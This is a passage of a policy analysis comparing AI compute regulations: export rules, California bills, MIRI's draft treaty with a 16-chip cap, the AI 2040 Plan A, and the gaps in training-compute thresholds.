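An operator that broke these rules would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million for related violations. These are small sums for a company with a cluster of this size, since 101,000 H100s cost billions of dollars.

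None of this would have limited hardware holdings. A company that used its cluster only for its own work would have had no customers to check, and the bill did not require owners to tell the state that a cluster existed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 does not appear to have revived the proposal. The summary in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, mentions no duties for cluster operators. It does mention CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that was also in SB 1047.

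### The AI Diffusion Rule

US export controls govern who may receive advanced chips. Before January 2025 they focused on China and some other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the last week of the Biden administration, extended the licence requirement to the whole world. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they also had a high "performance density". The H100's TPP of 15,840 was far above both figures.

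The rule divided countries into three groups. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, whose companies could receive chips without a limit on quantity. For China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, BIS would refuse licences by default. Every other country got an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s at 15,840 TPP each. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation, and would then refuse them.

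Every country outside the other two groups, large or small, had the same allocation. A government that gave the United States security assurances could get up to twice as much, or about 99,700 H100s. BIS had not set allocations for years after 2027.

Under the rule, BIS would have counted the chips it had licensed for export since the start of 2025 toward the allocation. It would not have counted chips already in the country or chips that arrived under two large exceptions, even though the rule described the allocation as a "permitted cumulative installed base", which sounds like a limit on holdings.

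One exception, for small orders, let a buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a company could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries. But the rule did not limit the number of buyers. Thirty unrelated companies could together have received about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's three-year allocation, and none of those chips would have counted toward that allocation.

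The other exception was for companies that BIS had approved as "validated end users" for their data centres. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to these companies did not use up the host country's allocation. Companies from the United States and the listed allies could apply for a single approval covering many countries, while companies from most other countries could apply one country at a time, with a separate TPP allocation for each.

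In return, validated companies had to meet security requirements for their chips, data, staff and supply chains. Those with multi-country approval also had to tell BIS the location of a new data centre at least 180 days before any chips arrived. This part of the rule resembles MIRI's proposal more closely than the country allocations do, because it made very large holdings depend on keeping the chips in known facilities that met the government's conditions. However, the conditions were meant to prevent theft and diversion, and approved companies could still train models of any size, subject to restrictions on whom they trained them for.

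The rule also used training compute. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, but exempted models trained with fewer operations than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. That threshold would have risen whenever someone published the weights of a better model, whereas the hardware allocation stayed fixed until BIS reviewed it.

Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. On 12 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The country allocations therefore never stopped a shipment,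 and there is no evidence of how well BIS could have kept count of exports against them.

### Sales to China in 2026

The older licence requirements survived, and the main question since then has been which chips may go to China. BIS's January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review of chips within set performance limits. Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, is within those limits, but the leading chips of Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, are not.

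An exporter must also show that US customers can still get enough of the chip, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the product, and provide evidence that the buyer has adequate security procedures. The total TPP of a given product shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half the total sold to US customers.

That last condition limits quantity, but unlike a hardware cap, the limit rises with US purchases. If US customers bought 400,000 H200s, exporters could seek licences to send up to 200,000 to China, and if US customers bought a million, the maximum would be 500,000. The rule therefore preserves a US lead without limiting the total. It also applies to all Chinese buyers together and does not limit how many chips any one of them may hold.

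In March 2026 news organisations reported that the administration had drafted a broader rule that would have tied licensing requirements to the size of a purchase. The administration withdrew the draft. Such a rule comes closer to a cap than a test based on a chip's speed does, because it treats a buyer of 100,000 chips differently from a buyer of 100. But it applies to individual purchases rather than total holdings, so a buyer can accumulate a large cluster through several modest purchases unless the government adds up the buyer's orders over time, as the Diffusion Rule did for small orders.

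### Bills on chip location and security

No US statute in force at the start of December 2026 required AI chips to report their location or contain a security mechanism, but Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act. The bill, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported chips have not been smuggled to prohibited destinations. Verification options include facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

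The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises that delay and notes that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted bill text supports both points. The bill also limits the requirement to chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred to or within a foreign country", so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

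By July 2026 congressional leaders had moved to add this bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. Until they do, BIS can approve sales of H200s to China.

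### Dividing up chips and limiting them

The table below converts the numbers in these rules into H100 equivalents, using 16-bit arithmetic, and compares them with the 16 chips in MIRI's draft. None of the listed rules is in force.

| Rule | Legal figure | Number of H100s | Multiple of 16 H100s | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, cluster | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 6,300 | Report to the government |
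| SB 1047, cluster | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 6,300 | Checks on large customers |
| Diffusion Rule, country that gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | 99,700 | 6,200 | Refusal of further licences |
| Diffusion Rule, other countries with an allocation | 790 million TPP | 49,900 | 3,100 | Refusal of further licences |
| Diffusion Rule, buyer in an allied country | 253 million TPP | 16,000 | 1,000 | Exporter files the buyer's certification with BIS |
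| Diffusion Rule, small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | 106 | Licence required |

The smallest of these figures, the amount a foreign buyer could receive each year without a licence, is about a hundred times MIRI's limit. The gap reflects different aims as well as different views of the danger. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the country allocation a "cap", but presented it as a way to keep US technology available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. BIS said it wanted to reduce the risks from the spread of the "largest clusters", but it was concerned about clusters in foreign countries, and the rule put no limit on American ones.

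Export controls divide computing capacity between countries. If BIS refuses a licence for a shipment to China, the manufacturer can sell the same chips to a company in the United States, which leaves the total number of AI chips in the world unchanged. The January 2026 policy makes supply to US customers a condition of selling to China. The controls achieve their purpose for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but someone who thinks superintelligence would be equally dangerous whoever built it would see no reduction in the danger.

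A hardware cap would apply to domestic holders too. A US company with 100,000 H100s currently needs no permission to own them, and since the 2023 order was revoked, it has no duty under that order to report them. Under MIRI's draft, it would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities, as a Chinese company would.

A government that wanted a cap could reuse some parts of the existing system. TPP provides a common unit for different chips, and the Diffusion Rule contained a method for counting one buyer's shipments over a year. The legal powers are harder to reuse, because export law applies to goods and technology going to foreign countries or recipients. Limiting how much hardware an American company may hold in the United States would probably require a new act of Congress.

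## What would a cap on chip holdings allow and forbid?

The best-known number for a hardware cap comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI suggest a limit of "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, are the type of chip that most AI companies use. Anyone with more than eight would need international monitoring to keep them legally. On the book's website, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* confirms that the limit would apply to private individuals and concedes that something would be lost if nobody could legally "own more than (say) eight unmonitored H100 GPUs from 2024".

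The word "say" shows that the limit of eight chips is an example. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a low limit because one that is too high could kill everyone, while one that is too low would hold up a few people's projects. They add that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. Their argument would also support a limit of four chips.

Two longer texts present the idea as draft law: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, and the draft agreement in MIRI's November 2025 report. Both set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. According to a footnote in the online treaty, this is twice the book's figure and "likely still safe for some time yet".

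The texts share most of their wording but differ on who would be in charge. The online treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-member council, which would decide most questions by majority vote. The report's version starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto.

### Which chips count together

Both texts apply the cap to a "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

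- They are in the same place.
- The links between the machines that hold them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
- Someone has networked them to work together.

The first test applies even to unconnected chips, so three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building. Two such servers hold exactly 16 chips, which seems to be legal, although neither the definition (more than 16) nor the exemption (less than 16) covers that number.

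The second test covers machines in different places. According to Scher and colleagues, its minimum speed of 25 gigabits per second is faster than any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people would not meet the test by accident. The third test has no minimum speed. Suppose two friends each keep ten H100s at home. They can use them separately without telling anyone, but if they connect them over the ordinary internet to train one model, they have a covered cluster of 20. The aim is to stop people from splitting a large training run across several sets of chips that are each below the limit.

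A company with 45,000 H100s in each of three data centres could have avoided reporting the chips under the 2023 US executive order. Under MIRI's draft, the same company would have three covered clusters, or one if it linked the data centres.

The cap allows fewer chips if they are newer and faster, and a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server, exceeds it. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they include any hardware that its owner could adapt for AI. Their examples of covered clusters include all supercomputers, which would include those used only for weather forecasting.

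The book refers to the chips a person owns, whereas the drafts count only chips in the same cluster. Someone with ten H100s in Lyon and ten in Oslo, with no link between them, would own 20 chips but have no covered cluster under the drafts. The drafts do forbid splitting up existing clusters to avoid the rule and rotating chips between sites to defeat monitoring.

### What happens to a covered cluster

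The duties fall on governments, which would have to impose them on companies and individuals through national law. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government must find the covered clusters on its territory and bring them into facilities it has declared to the agreement's technical body. It must also submit a register of the chips, with their location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

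Inspectors must be able to visit the declared facilities. The drafts suggest that a team should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a country has too many sites to monitor, the technical body can order it to combine them.

Moving chips requires 14 days' notice, even within a country. MIRI's draft also requires the technical body's approval, while the online treaty only lets inspectors watch the move. In an emergency, the government can move chips first and report the move afterwards. Broken chips count as working ones until officials certify their destruction, so an owner can't write off a chip and keep it.

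Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under the online treaty, officials would normally approve chip sales between member countries and refuse sales to anyone else.

The 120-day deadline may be hard to meet. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but might have to build new space for chips from smaller sites. They suggest an alternative timetable that gives governments ten days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and longer for the rest. But this would give a government intending to cheat more time to hide its smaller clusters.

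### Large data centres could stay open

Both drafts cap only unmonitored chips, not the total number a company or country may have. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could stay where it is and keep its private owner, as long as inspectors monitored it. The owner could go on running existing chatbots for customers or use the chips for work unrelated to AI.

Owners of smaller clusters might face more disruption. A university department with 20 H100s might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, because customers of cloud companies already work that way. They suggest that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation.

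Inspectors would have to supervise the large sites closely. At the efficiency MIRI assumes for 16 chips, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so occasional visits could easily miss a prohibited run. The online treaty requires continuous on-site verification. The owner of a declared cluster keeps it but has no guaranteed right to use it, because the owner must keep it switched off whenever inspectors cannot tell what it is doing.

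The website's notes on *Article VII*, the online treaty's verification article, explain why the treaty lets the chips continue to exist. A government can prevent large-scale training by making sure nobody has the hardware or by monitoring how people use it. Only monitoring lets people keep existing AI services, and it also gives countries a reason to join the treaty.

Scher and colleagues concede that destroying the chips and factories would be safer in one respect, because a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A country with working data centres could start almost immediately. They accept this shorter breakout time because they want a plan that governments might adopt.

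Both drafts restrict some research. The online treaty's list of restricted research includes better training methods and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Companies could then keep making and installing chips under supervision while officials limited or banned work on the next generation.

### What anyone could still do without permission

A person or company could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them or admitting inspectors. They could run existing models on them, including models with freely downloadable weights, and train new ones with up to 10²² FLOP. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so a large order might attract attention. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring registration of chips in such small holdings, partly because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once governments have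 listed every covered cluster.

### The limits on training

The same agreement limits what people may train, wherever the chips are. Training runs of up to 10²² FLOP need no approval, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are illegal. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.

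To get approval under MIRI's draft, a developer must give officials supervised access to its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and consent in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The online treaty is more lenient because it lets a developer go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend that period.

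MIRI estimates that a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars, which implies roughly $10,000 for a run at 10²². A French university could afford the smaller run from an ordinary research grant, but any run above 10²² would need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Officials could make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and could allow some runs above 10²⁴.

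The post-training limit deals with models that are already public. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments cannot stop people from running these models but can prevent large modifications.

### Why the training limits are so low

Nobody knows how much training compute a superintelligence would need. AI companies use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small experiments, to forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text. MIRI's researchers argue that these formulas cannot determine where to set a legal limit, because accuracy at predicting text doesn't directly show whether a model can do something dangerous, and because the formulas hold only if training methods and data stay the same. They describe their own limit as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP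 is too little to produce superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

Because of that uncertainty, MIRI's researchers set the limit below the compute used to train existing models that they consider safe. Training took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5×10²⁴ FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two capable models with downloadable weights. The researchers compare the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

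They also expected a delay of one or two years before any agreement took effect. They cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after two years what would take 9×10²⁴ FLOP at the start, which is more than either of those two models used. A limit that seems to require less capable models when negotiators write it might therefore permit some progress by the time it applies.

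The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Officials could also monitor runs between the two thresholds to see whether training methods were improving despite the research ban. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that higher limits would be easier to enforce, because a run on 100,000 chips is more noticeable than one on 1,000, but they gave this little weight.

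The table shows how differently MIRI's draft and existing law would treat a new general-purpose language model of each size.

| Training compute | MIRI's draft | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed | Normally no duties | No duties |
| 5×10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Normally no duties | No duties |
| 5×10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | No duties |
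| 5×10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | No duties |
| 5×10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited | Systemic-risk duties | No duties |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited | Systemic-risk duties | Transparency and incident reports, and more for large companies |

MIRI sets a lower number for its prohibition than existing laws set for reporting duties. If legislators agreed on how dangerous models of each size were, one would expect them to set the higher number for a prohibition, because a mistaken prohibition does more harm than a mistaken reporting duty. MIRI's researchers accept a ban on many harmless models because they think that missing one dangerous model could lead to human extinction. A reader who commented on their explanation warned that regulators would find limits so far below existing law politically unacceptable, and suggested that the existing thresholds reflect political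 feasibility more than safety. MIRI partly agreed in its reply, and added that its analysis had focused largely on safety.

The gap is wider for modified models. Under the EU's one-third rule, someone who modifies a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft would make modifying the same model illegal at 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of that amount. However, the draft's limits apply to each training run, not to a model's cumulative compute.

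### Why 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips mainly to fit the training limits, since a prohibited run would take two years on a cluster that size. The same run would take four years on the book's eight chips.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old games consoles. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the book's website, argues that advanced AI chips are specialised enough for governments to track them with little effect on other computing.

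A still lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit is already well below that, and MIRI concedes in its explanation of the training limits that 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The number is a compromise between what Scher and colleagues consider safe and what governments could detect.

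They also allow the limit to be cut to eight. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The same procedure would apply to the training limits.

One reader of MIRI's announcement objected that a limit of 16 chips was far too low. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would take 1,981 years to match them. Since those runs had caused no catastrophe, the reader proposed raising the limit to 64 H100s. Even with methods ten times as efficient, that cluster would need about 50 years to match those runs.

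MIRI's researchers replied that the disagreement arose largely because they had started from a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 5×10²⁶. They also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which would roughly halve the reader's figure to about 1,000 years.

The reply is sound but incomplete. A cluster of 64 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so anyone who accepts that training limit has good reason to reject a cluster of that size. The reader's calculation also allows for only a tenfold improvement in training methods, which would take about two years at the rate MIRI cites. But the reader's main point was that much larger runs had done no such harm, and MIRI's researchers agree that the leading models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The case for 16 chips therefore depends on how large a safety margin governments want and whether they can slow the improvement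 of training methods.

### Plan A and a rising ceiling

Governments can control chips without banning better AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040*, a scenario that describes what its six authors think governments should do. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI continues to advance under supervision. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo summed up the aim as "progress every year but it's not crazy".

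The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario and supports it, lists its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres would need strong protection against cyberattacks, and those that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Eventually the chips would contain a mechanism that let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

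Alexander's list mentions no allowance for small buyers. If there is none, the owner of a single H100 would face more requirements under Plan A than under MIRI's draft. Ordinary laptops and phones would need no licence. Training one leading model on them would take 5–10% of the world's supply, according to the plan's estimate. If production of consumer devices were on course to roughly double, governments might have to limit it with tradable permits or have the devices redesigned so that they could not train AI.

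The deal would start much like MIRI's, with both countries declaring their computing facilities and everyone pausing new training runs. In Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), companies then resume training in the early 2030s, in monitored data centres and under a ceiling on their models' capabilities that the two governments raise together. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when models match the most capable humans, and use those models to work on making superintelligence safe. MIRI's draft has no comparable schedule. Its limits could stay in place for decades, and any relaxation would depend on conditions such as years of success in alignment research (work on giving AI the goals its developers intend).

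The plans also treat research in opposite ways. MIRI's draft restricts work on better training methods, whereas Plan A requires leading companies to publish theirs, so that each country can see what the other is doing and many companies can reach the ceiling. But Plan A forbids companies from releasing the weights of new leading models, because a secret project could use them. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one critic argued that if ideas were exchanged freely, someone would probably find an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, by having most improvement come from larger training runs.

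The plan therefore includes more hardware. Passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* describe new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, each within reach of the rival's forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Thomas Larsen, another author, accepts that building so many data centres makes any failure of the rules more dangerous. He thinks building them is worthwhile only if advancing quickly has large benefits and if verification and the threat of destruction are reliable.

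The AI Futures Project favors continuing some AI development over a complete halt because it thinks a halt would plausibly break down "within a decade or so". It estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Treaties can also collapse for political reasons. However, the project says people should prefer a halt if they expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in training more capable models early on.

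A commenter in the same discussion proposed a version of Plan A that would come closer to a cap on the world's total chips. It would heavily restrict the supply of computing power instead of building more data centres, but let research on algorithms continue. The commenter thought this might buy 15 to 30 years by itself. MIRI's draft does not limit total supply, so a government that wanted such a limit would have to add a production quota to the draft's supervision rules.

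## What does a training-compute threshold catch, and what does it miss?

A training-compute threshold is good at catching the few companies that can afford very large training runs. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars. At the same price per operation, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million and 10²⁶ about $100 million, so runs of that size are deliberate. People who train models at home won't come close, because one H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Most other computing doesn't count toward the threshold, so a weather service can run its supercomputer all year without adding to a training total.

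Developers can estimate a training run's compute in advance, so a regulator can also ask for a safety plan before there is a model to test, release or steal.

Falling compute prices slowly weaken the link between compute and wealth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million in five years, and smaller companies would begin to cross the threshold.

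### Which models cross the lines

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how capable a model can be below the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of those numbers, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is a third of the threshold. The model counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, but the law does not presume that it has systemic risk.

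GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, falls between the European and Californian thresholds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that its training used 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares these models with several others. MIRI's draft would have prohibited every training run in the table.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
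|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3×10²⁴ | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5×10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6×10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Largest runs of 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Largest runs of 2026, if the trend held | 2.5×10²⁷ | Yes | Yes |

The last row is an extrapolation, because leading developers seldom publish the training compute of their newest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the largest runs at about five times a year, and the table applies that rate to the 2025 figure. Some leading models of 2026 may be smaller. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship when it came out, took about an eighth of the compute of the largest runs that year.

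Under California's law, a developer that has trained any model with more than 10²⁶ operations must follow the rules for frontier developers, but it needs to publish transparency reports only for models above that line. If OpenAI has trained such a model, the law covers the company, but a new model of GPT-5's size would not need a report. The EU applies systemic-risk duties to each model separately, so duties on a company's largest model do not extend to its smaller ones.

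### The same ability for less compute

The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it misses capable models as training becomes more efficient. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with more compute than the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, did at least as well on widely used tests with about a sixth of the training compute, which put it well below the threshold.

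Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance, as researchers find network designs that learn more from each operation, select better training data, and improve the balance between model size and the amount of data. The usual estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is that the compute needed halves about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.83, per year, which most writers round to three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, an equally good one would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The difference in training compute between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 is close to what this rate predicts, but DeepSeek-V3 was the better model, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

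Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from three to 60. The choice of estimate matters a great deal to legislators. The table shows how long it would take, if each rate continued, before models trained at two lower thresholds could match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

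| Yearly fall in compute needed | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Part of the spread comes from the difficulty of measuring progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute, and for improvements among models trained with similar compute. In the second comparison, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on the paper's capability scale, a sixteenfold difference. The paper also warns that a careless version of its method could take a fivefold difference between two models released a month apart, extend it over a year, and produce an improvement of 5¹² (about 244 million) times a year.

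*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a single yearly rate can describe algorithmic progress. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Developers replaced an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and began training on more data relative to model size. If this is right, a company training with 10²⁶ FLOP has gained far more from recent research than someone limited to 10²², and low thresholds such as MIRI's become less effective more slowly than the usual estimate implies. The evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments, so I would not base a legal limit on it.

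 Automation could also make past rates a poor guide, because algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering that AI may increasingly do itself.

### More thinking after training

A trained model often does better if it works longer on a problem, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Across various models and tests, using 100 times as much inference compute typically raises the score from about 20% to about 80%.

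The extra computation a model uses to generate a longer answer doesn't count as training compute, and it is tiny by comparison. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size uses roughly 7×10¹⁰ FLOP for each token it generates. Lengthening an answer from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the total to about 7×10¹⁵ FLOP, less than a 400-millionth of the compute used to train the model.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference compute could break the whole threshold approach, because a user could apply it to raise a model trained below the threshold to the level of one trained above it. But Ord adds that the gains from a given technique eventually level off, and that getting past that point takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well.

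Counting inference toward the legal total would make a model's legal status depend on who was using it and how, since the same model might answer a student's question in a second and work on a company's problem for a week. Ord suggests that adding a second, lower threshold might keep the approach workable.

### Modest training of a strong model

Developers usually have to train a model to reason at length, and that training does count toward the thresholds in the EU and California. But it can add a lot of ability with little compute. DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model, R1, largely through reinforcement learning. By the company's own figures, the score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 39% to 80%. Total training compute rose only from about 3×10²⁴ to about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, still far below the EU's threshold. A compute threshold counts every operation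 equally, although an operation in post-training may add much more ability than one in pre-training.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that better post-training adds the equivalent of a further threefold efficiency gain each year. Combined with larger runs and better pre-training, this makes the best models improve as if their training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but the timing alone does not show that they caused it.

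The gap is wider when someone other than the original provider fine-tunes a model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For an open model trained with as much compute as GPT-5, 1% is 6.6×10²³ FLOP. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company modifying that model would take on a provider's duties only if it used more than 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times as much. It could therefore train the model in a dangerous speciality, or train away its refusals, without having any provider duties to the Commission. The original provider would still have its duties, but its safety tests might no longer describe the model people were using. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training would catch this example.

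### Learning from another model

Even MIRI's limit can miss distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had generated largely with its own models. The fine-tuned model scored 73% on the same AIME problems. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, the resulting model scored only 47%.

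If each example contained 10,000 tokens and the model went through the whole set twice, the fine-tuning would have taken about 3×10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of the compute originally used to train the Qwen model, and far below MIRI's post-training limit. The result shows that a small amount of training can transfer a valuable skill, although one mathematics contest is narrow evidence and a distilled model may be weaker than its teacher at other things.

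If training the teacher model takes a run above the threshold, the law still applies when the ability first appears, and the developer can try to stop other companies from collecting the model's answers in bulk. It loses that control once it releases the weights. In DeepSeek's case, the teacher model was also below the EU's threshold.

### The dispute over the EU's number

As training runs get larger, more models exceed a fixed threshold each year. At the same time, better methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute and stay below the threshold. Whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold depends on which trend one considers the bigger problem.

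Epoch AI identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number of new ones increasing every year. A regulator that expected to examine a handful of models closely could have far more than its staff can handle.

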